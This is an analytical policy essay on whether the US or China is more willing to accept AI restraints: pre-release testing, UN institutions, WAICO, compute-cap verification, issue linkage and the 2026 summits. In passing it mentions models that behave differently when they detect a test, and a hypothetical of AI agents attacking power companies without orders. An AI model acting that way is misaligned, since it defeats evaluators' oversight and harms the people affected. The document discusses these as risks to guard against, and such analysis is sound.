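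China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television, he called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology but did not mention model testing. Beijing did not publicly repeat Bessent's expectation.

There is no public sign that the exchange had taken place by December 5, though officials could have compared methods privately. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention testing. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That report is second-hand, but it fits what the two governments have published. It also says that Trump opposed "strong regulations" on AI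 that day. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Exchanging testing practices would be useful because the two governments can't match each other's testing until they agree on what counts as a test and what counts as a failure. It wouldn't restrain either side, since each could explain how it tests and then carry on as before. They would have to be careful about what they shared, because a good test of hacking ability contains realistic attacks, and a good test of biological misuse shows which steps in making a weapon are hard. The two sides would probably start with general methods, such as how long to test and how to prevent a model from behaving differently when it detects a test.

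### How the wording decides who lags

Bessent's phrase, "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", doesn't specify what the tests should look for or whether they are mandatory, so both governments can say they already do it. A matching condition would need more precise wording, and each government could propose terms that its own practice already meets.

On a scale that measures only how compulsory testing is, 0 means no testing, 1 means voluntary testing, 2 means compulsory testing or reporting, and 3 means a compulsory test that can stop a release. China is at 3 and the US federal government is at 1. If neither went beyond its present practice, the shared floor would be 1 and the United States would be the laggard.

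Now suppose they measure only government testing for catastrophic risk, with 0 for none, 1 for guidance that names the dangers, 2 for official tests of models that companies volunteer, and 3 for official tests of every frontier model. The United States scores 2 and China, judging by what it has published, scores 1, so the lower score is again 1 but is now China's.

| Promise that both make | What China would have to change | What the United States would have to change |
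|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before release | Nothing | Pass a law or issue a binding order |
| Government testing for catastrophic risk | Start official tests for these dangers | Nothing |
| Compulsory testing for catastrophic risk | Add these dangers to its filing procedure and cover open weights | Make its existing tests binding |

If the two countries promised only to make testing compulsory, the world might be no safer from AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, because China could keep its present list of 31 risks and the United States could copy it. Both governments would learn something about dangerous models from matching voluntary tests, but companies in either country could refuse to take part or release a model that did badly.

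Only the combined promise would deal with both problems. China seems to need to set up less, because it already has the officials, the procedure and the power to refuse a service. Its standards committee could add a sixth category to the list without a new law, although designing good tests would take longer. The United States has experienced testers but would need a federal statute or another order with legal force, and Trump opposes strong regulation.

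However, enforcing a testing rule could be harder than writing one. Beijing would have to hold back its best models when they failed, while its companies are trying to catch up. It would also have to decide whether a company could publish the weights of a model that had failed, and China is reluctant to limit open release.

### Verdict on each kind of testing

The United States is very likely less willing than China (about 85% confidence) to accept mandatory pre-release testing that can block a model's release. China has had such a system for AI services offered to the public since 2023, while the US government has revoked its own reporting requirement, tried to override state laws and made its new framework voluntary. A federal law making the 30-day review binding would overturn this judgement.

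China is probably more reluctant than the United States about government testing for catastrophic risk (about 60% confidence). It did not join the 2024 Seoul statement on thresholds for severe risk, and it has no published programme like CAISI's. Confidence is low because nobody is known to have made China an offer on testing, and its security agencies may test models in secret. The judgement would need revising if Chinese officials described such tests in an exchange with the Americans.

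The United States is again probably more reluctant than China to accept compulsory testing for catastrophic risk (about 65% confidence), because it objects to compulsion itself, whereas China's compulsory system leaves these dangers out. For now, both governments' conduct supports only a voluntary minimum standard for testing, with each side choosing what to test for.

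## United Nations institutions for AI

No United Nations body can stop a state from training, releasing or using an AI model. The General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN could therefore restrain either country only with that country's agreement.

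### What the General Assembly has created

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on civilian AI in 2024 and supported the other's. The Assembly adopted the American text on March 21 and the Chinese text on July 1, both without a vote. The American text encouraged governments to have AI systems tested for risks before deployment, and called on them not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. The Chinese text called on richer countries to help poorer ones develop AI skills and infrastructure. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that suited China because American export controls were keeping advanced chips from its companies. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the Chinese resolution as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty.

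The American text came closer to restraint, because it dealt with testing and described systems that nobody should use. But it set no deadlines or reporting duties, and it left each government to judge its own systems.

In September 2024, an expert group advising the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. It also considered an international AI agency that could monitor states and enforce rules, but did not recommend one at that stage. World leaders accepted the panel and the dialogue a few days later in the Global Digital Compact, and the Biden administration joined the consensus. The UN General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325 on August 26, 2025, again without a vote.

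The panel's 40 experts serve until February 2029 and publish an annual report, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre explains. They assess existing research and have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data. The resolution calls for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

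The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Its mandate is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and support open discussion (quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, and the two co-chairs wrote a summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

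### China's organisation outside the UN

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. By August it had 37 members, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, and the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

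Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nonetheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that Beijing talks of "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. Basu expects China to build agreement among WAICO's members first and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN.

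The agreement covers only civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build capacity, align their rules and technical standards, and encourage an open-source ecosystem. None of these functions involves inspecting developers or limiting what they build. The open-source function would, if anything, increase the number of models anyone can download.

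WAICO's voting rules are more demanding than its functions. Two-thirds of the members must attend a meeting of the Council, its decision-making body. Members first seek consensus and, if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted. China could therefore lose a vote in the organisation it founded. That is a concession, but a small one as long as the Council decides nothing that would restrict Chinese developers.

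Magliveras speculates that WAICO could eventually adopt legally binding principles, but a member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice. He also points out that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With only three members, two could hold a meeting, and a single vote could settle a question if the other member present abstained.

| Body or text | Powers | What it asks of a government |
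|---|---|---|
| American-led resolution, March 2024 | Recommends | To have AI systems tested before deployment |
| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | Recommends | To help poorer countries develop AI |
| UN scientific panel, created 2025 | Publishes assessments | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue, created 2025 | Hosts discussions | To share experience |
| WAICO, signed 2026 | Coordinates projects and standards | To pay annual contributions and give a year's notice before leaving |

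### The American record

Under Biden, the United States led one UN resolution on AI and joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact. In September 2024, his administration also signed a binding treaty outside the UN, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The convention lets each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and it exempts national security. Biden never sent it to the Senate. His administration was therefore willing to accept some international rules on AI, but it left no evidence that it would have accepted a UN limit on frontier models.

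The Trump administration let the August 2025 resolution pass without asking for a vote, but on September 24 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump had been less hostile in his speech to the General Assembly the day before. He proposed an AI system to help verify the international ban on biological weapons, and hoped that the UN could play a constructive role. His proposal did not involve inspecting AI laboratories, but he evidently saw some use for international verification.

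In February 2026 the American representative requested a vote on the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly usually approves such lists without one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, and only Paraguay voted with the United States. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Two Americans still serve on the panel because its members act in a personal capacity.

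The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, to the Geneva Dialogue in July, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. More than 60 ministers took part, according to CADE. Washington had called the event an overreach, and its decision to send an adviser suggests that it wanted to be heard without lending the event much prestige.

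Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that on September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Earlier that day, Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging dangers and called for a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks. Trump said the Justice Department would watch AI closely at home.

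Some of this record reflects a general dislike of the UN. At a 2025 meeting where delegates also discussed the panel and the Dialogue, the United States cast the only vote against a text on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations. Trump's government has also left the World Health Organization and several bodies that deal with cybersecurity and online freedom. Because the government opposes the UN on many subjects, its rejection of an AI panel is weaker evidence of its views on AI. Trump agreed to a channel with Xi for AI safety two days after denouncing a globalist scheme.

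### The American case against global AI governance

The administration's main argument is economic. Trump told the Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had made the same case in June at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Thirty-four other countries joined the United States in a statement supporting AI growth. Washington is therefore willing to work through international groups if it can choose the members and the purpose. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so other countries don't necessarily have to choose between them.

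The UN bodies have no power to slow AI development. The AI panel assesses published research and makes no recommendations, so it can't delay a model's release. Americans who distrust the panel could argue that weak institutions sometimes lead to strong ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. Magliveras already imagines the General Assembly asking the AI panel to draft a legal instrument. Their worry is therefore reasonable, but a treaty would bind the United States only if it consented, as it did to the climate convention.

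A second argument, made by Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, is that the spread of China's approach to governance and standards would help Chinese companies export their models and raise costs for American ones. This is plausible, since a company whose products already meet a common standard has an advantage over one that must change them. But it is at least as good an argument for taking part. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and American diplomats can't do much of that from outside. Basu sees the American retreat as an opening for Beijing.

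Leicht, a writer on AI policy, gives a more basic reason for American indifference in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that the United States needs little from other countries because it could regulate most current problems through its own federal and state institutions. That is true of a chatbot harming American users, since an American regulator can deal with the company, but much less true of an attack that someone abroad carries out with a model downloaded from a foreign developer. After the February vote, Spain's representative similarly said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can manage alone. The European Union told the Dialogue that cooperation was needed to avoid a "race to the bottom", according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

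The American representative also argued in February that the UN should concentrate on its core missions, including international peace and security. This objection has some force against a UN programme on AI and farming, but less against work on the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks between states, which clearly concerns peace and security.

### Whether China has backed limits through the UN

China has supported every UN text on civilian AI discussed here, by voting for it, sponsoring it or joining the consensus. But in its own proposals, China asks the UN mainly to spread AI and protect each state's freedom to develop it, so this record does not show that China would accept UN restraints.

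Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It is the strongest Chinese statement on the subject, but it gave the institution no powers. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. China (2025) resubmitted the initiative that November to a UN commission on science and technology, including its principle of giving equal weight to development and security. The 2025 action plan calls the UN the main channel and supports the Global Digital Compact. It also recommends risk testing and sharing safety information, but does not specify any consequences for a country whose models fail the tests.

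Chinese diplomats have kept the same priorities in the new bodies. After voting for the panel's members, China's representative urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". At the Geneva Dialogue, Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). That definition protects countries from American pressure not to buy Chinese AI, but does not limit what China may sell.

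When Xi presented WAICO in July, he called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to strengthen security. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, points out that human control of AI in China effectively means control by bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Xi's proposal is compatible with strict regulation inside each country and no outside inspection. China also plans to offer about 5,000 training places through groups it leads or plays a large role in. This costs money and is good evidence that China wants influence in developing countries, but not that it wants restraint.

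China does not appear to have publicly proposed a binding UN limit on civilian AI or offered to open its own laboratories to UN inspectors. The closest it has come is saying that it supports a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. China isn't opposed to binding rules or inspections in principle. It signed the UN convention on cybercrime in 2025, and it accepts international inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the United States does. Neither treaty required it to open its most valuable commercial technology to outsiders.

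A separate Chatham House analysis states flatly that China can't accept checks that give a third party access to confidential weights and training processes, but it cites no case of China refusing such an offer. Leicht sees the same obstacle for both countries, because both regard their leading models as strategic assets. His version is more convincing because an American inspection treaty would also need Senate approval. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which is the strongest claim the public evidence supports.

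China can also expect other governments not to press it very hard. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many developing countries have no frontier developers to restrain and want better access to AI. A state can win their support by offering models and training, and it risks little by calling for UN leadership when most members are asking the UN for the same things.

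### Why matching works poorly here

The United States and China can match each other on a compute cap or a testing rule, but an international institution may carry on without either of them. If China had promised to take part in the UN panel only as far as the United States did, it would have had to vote against appointing the panel's experts in February. The Assembly would still have appointed them, because this required only a majority, and the vote would have been 116 to three if no other state had changed sides.

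China also has little reason to make such a promise. A state may benefit most from joining an institution without its rival, because it then has more influence over appointments, agendas and draft standards. If the United States stays away, China gains nothing by staying away too. Six weeks after Trump's speech to the Assembly, China ratified the WAICO agreement, which will take effect without an American signature.

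Whether each country matches the other's restraint matters again when an institution tries to limit frontier AI. The UN panel's first report estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A UN limit that both refused would cover only the remaining 10% or so. If China joined without the United States, the limit would cover about 25%, and Chinese developers would hold back while the United States, their largest competitor, continued. Beijing would almost certainly insist that the United States join before accepting such a limit.

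Negotiators can make a treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, including the United States and China. Both signed it that year, but neither has ratified it. The ban is therefore still not in force, although the organisation preparing for it has built a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions. A UN agreement on frontier AI could easily end up the same way, with an active secretariat but no limit in force.

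### Participation and binding limits in December 2026

The United States is almost certainly less willing than China to take part in UN institutions for AI (about 95% confidence). It voted against the panel's members, sent an adviser to the Dialogue and rejected international control of AI before the Assembly in 2026. It could quickly become more willing to participate under another president, since the Biden administration supported the plan for both bodies two years earlier.

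The United States is probably also more reluctant than China to accept binding limits on civilian AI from a UN body, but confidence in this judgment is much lower, at about 65%. Trump has publicly ruled out such limits, whereas China has supported talks about an institution without specifying what powers it would have. If the limits came with inspections of leading laboratories, there would be no good basis for ranking the two governments, because American officials reject the authority of such a body and Chinese officials have never said they would let one inspect their laboratories. A Chinese proposal to give WAICO or a UN agency the right to inspect Chinese developers would be the first strong evidence that Beijing's support for the UN extends to restraint on AI.

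## How verification, bargaining and changes of government move the floors

The UN cannot restrain either government without its consent, so a shared limit on frontier AI would probably have to start as a bargain between the two. The floors worked out so far assume that each state judges every issue separately and trusts the other to comply. In practice, negotiators trade concessions across issues and ask for proof of compliance, which moves the floors.

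States A and B in the earlier example would accept (2, 6, 4) and (5, 1, 4), so the floors are (2, 1, 4). Suppose A agrees to go up to 4 on issue 1 if B goes up to 3 on issue 2. Trading concessions across issues in this way is called linkage. The states would now accept (4, 6, 4) and (5, 3, 4), and the floors rise to (4, 3, 4) because each state has moved on the issue where it was the laggard.

Now suppose that neither state will observe a limit unless it can check that the other does too, and that they can check restraint only up to (1, 4, 3). Matched restraint then falls to (1, 3, 3). The rule is

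f(k) = min(a(A,k), a(B,k), v(k)),

where v(k) is the highest level of restraint on issue k that each state can verify in the other.

Even (1, 3, 3) may not last. B moved on issue 2 because A promised more restraint on issue 1, but B can't verify any of that extra restraint, so the verified level on issue 1 stays at 1. If B then takes back its concession, the floors drop to (1, 1, 3). Being unable to verify restraint on one issue can therefore end restraint on another that both states could have checked.

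The rule is too strict for promises that neither side wants to break. Nobody can verify the 2024 promise by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, yet both made it, probably because neither wants a machine to decide. Verification matters most where a side would gain by cheating, and a compute cap is the clearest case.

### What inspectors would have to check

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the policing of a hardware limit into three tasks: stopping monitored data centers from breaking the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are technically possible today, because inspectors could in the last resort cut a site's power or halt chip production. There are few factories to watch, since TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips and only three firms make the fast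 memory that goes with them.

As the limit gets stricter, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to become impractical. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, a site of that size would finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, one of 10²⁵ in a month and one of 10²⁶ in nine and a half months. A run that broke a 10²⁴ ceiling could therefore be over before anyone noticed the building, whereas one that broke a 10²⁶ ceiling would leave most of a year for someone to discover the site through an informer or an electricity bill.

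Known data centers present a different problem, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator records what its chips did and shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million. The operator would have to explain 90% of its hours to rule out such a run within the month, and 99% to rule out one of 10²⁴. A verifier could test the records by repeating some of the declared work, but only in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak secrets.

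A less intrusive method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still run a model for customers, but it couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough for an efficient large training run. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods they survey need years of development. They also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If so, the two governments partly determine how much can be verified by deciding whom to let in.

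| Restraint | What a rival has to see | What it could verify now |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Where the chips are and what they do | High ceilings, if inspectors have access; low ceilings poorly |
| Limit on open release | Public download sites | Almost any level, but only after publication |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | The weapons' software and how troops use it | Very little |
| Pre-release testing | That the tested model is the one in use | Whether rules exist, but not much about the results |
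| Taking part in UN bodies | Votes and attendance | Everything |

Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models in a sealed part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved, which would keep the model hidden from the testers. Existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined state. Weapons are even harder to verify, because a software update could remove the need for human approval overnight and no army wants to show its rival the code.

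### Which state resists inspection more

Neither government has published a position on foreign inspection of its AI industry. The closest American statement came from Trump on September 26, 2026, the day after Xi's visit to Washington ended. KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He did not mention inspectors, but he is unlikely to let them into American laboratories if he holds this view.

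The closest evidence of China's attitude to verification concerns chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", after American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Location reporting is one of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart discuss. Beijing was objecting to a device that Washington might impose on China alone, so it might accept one that both governments controlled. It already accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants.

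Inspection would fall more heavily on the United States than on China. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed an agreement that would put all but the smallest collections of AI chips under monitoring. If both countries signed it, inspectors would have about five times as much to monitor in the United States as in China, based on the UN panel's estimate of computing power, and American companies would bear most of the expense and the risk of leaks. Washington could complain that the treaty mainly policed Americans, even though its terms were formally equal.

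Suspicion of hiding chips would fall more heavily on China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, leaving 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. If Chinese companies hid 5% of the chips attributed to China, and the hidden chips performed like H100s, the companies could use them to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under two months.

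Beijing also has more to lose from an accurate count of AI chips. The count would show how many smuggled chips Chinese companies hold and how many chips Huawei can make, and American officials could use both figures to tighten export controls. Inspectors would have to enter China's chip factories, because monitoring TSMC would miss whatever those factories produce. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. But a Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could face prosecution for revealing state secrets, so these methods would probably uncover more in the United States.

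China is therefore probably more reluctant than the United States to allow a full count of its chips (about 60% confidence). Trump's remark suggests that Washington would be harder to persuade on access to its best models, but it is too little evidence for a ranking while Beijing says nothing. China can already learn a good deal about American data centers from building permits, company accounts and the press, so the level at which a compute cap can be verified depends mostly on what Americans can see in China, even though the United States is probably less willing than China to accept a low cap.

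### Trades between issues

The most natural trade would be more chips for China in return for a limit on publishing the weights of its best models. With more chips, Chinese developers could serve more customers themselves, so they would lose less by limiting publication. Washington could license the chips in quarterly batches for as long as no Chinese frontier weights appeared online, a condition anyone could check.

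American officials have shown no interest in loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese concessions on open models. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that when the two sides met to discuss AI in September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reports that Bessent had said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. For an official who believes that, almost no Chinese concession on open models would be worth a large increase in Chinese computing power. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls further and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, Reuters reported.

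Beijing has its own reasons to refuse to give up open release in exchange for American chips. After Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025, a Chinese company that planned its business around American chips would be taking a risk, and the next president could cut off the supply. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200s they can already get under licence, because China is trying to build its own chips. If he is right, permission to buy more H200s is worth little to Beijing, and only the most advanced chips would tempt it.

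A trade in testing rules looks more promising because it needs no chips. Washington could make its voluntary 30-day review compulsory, and Beijing could extend its compulsory tests to cover cyberattacks and biological weapons and apply those tests to open-weight models. As with A and B, each government would concede on the point where it is more reluctant than the other. The main obstacles are Trump's dislike of regulation and Chinese developers' wish to publish quickly.

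The two governments have shown that they can keep a bargain covering several issues, though AI safety was not among them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists concessions with fixed dates. The United States suspended higher tariffs on Chinese goods until November 10, 2026, and China agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. Washington also suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by those on its blacklist. Export controls are therefore sometimes negotiable, even if the United States has not negotiated over the chips themselves. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months.

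Tariffs suit this kind of bargain unusually well. Importers know at once whether a government has kept its word, and a government that feels cheated can restore its own tariff within days. Neither government could respond as effectively to a secret training run or to weights that a company had already published.

### How one limit depends on another

The example of A and B also assumes that restraint on one issue works equally well whatever happens on the others, which isn't true of compute and open release. Suppose both countries agree to cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations, but a company has already published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶. Anyone can download it and train it further with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 1% of the original amount and half the cap. The result could well be more capable than any model trained from scratch under the cap.

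The treaty could count the compute used to train the original model, as California's law does when it adds later rounds of training to the total. Any further training of the published model would then break the rule. Inspectors could enforce this against large companies, but they couldn't stop thousands of people from using their own machines to train copies they already had. As long as open release is unlimited, a compute cap mainly slows progress beyond the best published model.

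The order of the two limits matters because nobody can recall published weights. If a release limit starts a year after the cap, the stronger models published during that year stay in circulation. A release limit has some value even without a cap, because it keeps the most dangerous models out of criminals' hands. If the United States is the main obstacle to a low cap and China is the main obstacle to a release limit, each could reasonably say that its own concession is worth much less without the other's.

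Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate for monitoring to succeed. Selling China more chips in return for closed weights could therefore raise the floor on release but make a compute cap harder to police. But licensed chips are easier to track than smuggled ones, and Washington could make monitoring a condition of each sale. Whether the deal helped or hurt verification would depend on whether Beijing accepted that condition.

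Military programmes create a similar gap. A cap that covered only companies would leave armed forces free to train larger models, and neither government could easily prove that its own forces were not doing so.

### Changes of government and exit clauses

A matching promise that rested on presidential orders could end when the next president takes office on January 20, 2029, as abruptly as Biden's AI order did. A statute or a treaty would be harder to undo, but no AI agreement is close to having the Senate votes a treaty needs.

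Good verification protects a state from a rival's cheating, but it cannot stop the rival from changing its mind and withdrawing. China has seen an inspected agreement fail this way. In 2015 the Obama administration, China and four other powers reached a deal with Iran that limited its nuclear programme. Trump took the United States out in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

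This risk lowers what a state will offer, especially when the restraint is hard to reverse. Suppose B loses 30 units by dismantling a data center and gains 10 units from each year of mutual restraint. B breaks even after three years, so it should refuse a deal that may well end in two, even if it trusts the current president completely. If B only has to switch the chips off, losing 5 units a year, it comes out ahead from the first year and can switch them on again when A leaves the deal. Governments that doubt each other's future policy should therefore find it easier to match reversible restraints.

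Exit clauses can make states more willing to sign. Finke argues that governments' views of AI may change faster than their views on other subjects, and that a state with no acceptable way to withdraw is more likely to violate the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty with no exit provision unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even a written clause can lead to disputes. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

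A state that leaves the agreement and one that stays have different interests in how much notice withdrawal requires. The four months Finke recommends is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Short notice lets both signatories respond quickly if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, but it gives the remaining signatory less time to react if its rival has spent months preparing in secret. If the agreement has a fixed end date, companies could also stockpile chips and data for the day it expires.

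A new American government could also raise the floors, as Biden's record on safety reporting and UN bodies suggests. Under a matching condition, this would matter most where the United States is currently the more reluctant state. China is probably more reluctant on open release, so the floor there would stay at whatever Beijing accepted, even if a friendlier president promised more.

Beijing seems to be planning for American policy to stay erratic. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, writes that China remains wary because Trump's administration has pressed ahead with competitive measures even as he has made conciliatory gestures. After the Shenzhen summit, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new chip curbs and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the truce. China's leadership is more stable but can change policy without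 public debate, so Washington might get less warning of a Chinese reversal than Beijing would of an American one.

### The three meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and agreed on a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* finds that this allowed bargaining over farm products, energy and consumer goods but left AI, advanced chips, military technology and export controls "outside the room". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more positive, crediting the meeting with helping to put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. Both can be right, since the leaders could improve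 the tone without negotiating any limits.

Talks about AI became more concrete on September 20, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and presented his proposal that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, but Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

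It accepted within a week. The resulting dialogue and incident channel appear in both the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Together they are the seventh item on the Chinese list. The two armed forces had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication, but the ministry said they would do so "as soon as possible".

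Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel may be most useful for explaining accidents. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese power companies without orders, Beijing would notice the attack but might think it was deliberate. A quick warning with technical details could prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't restrain either country's AI, and it adds little to verification, because each government decides what to report and one that had secretly broken a compute cap would be unlikely to disclose it.

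Xi wanted a little more than this, while Trump wanted a little less. On September 28, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing had endorsed the new dialogue. Two days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that the country led China by at least a year, though most estimates put the lead at four to eight months, and accused China of wanting to stop American progress.

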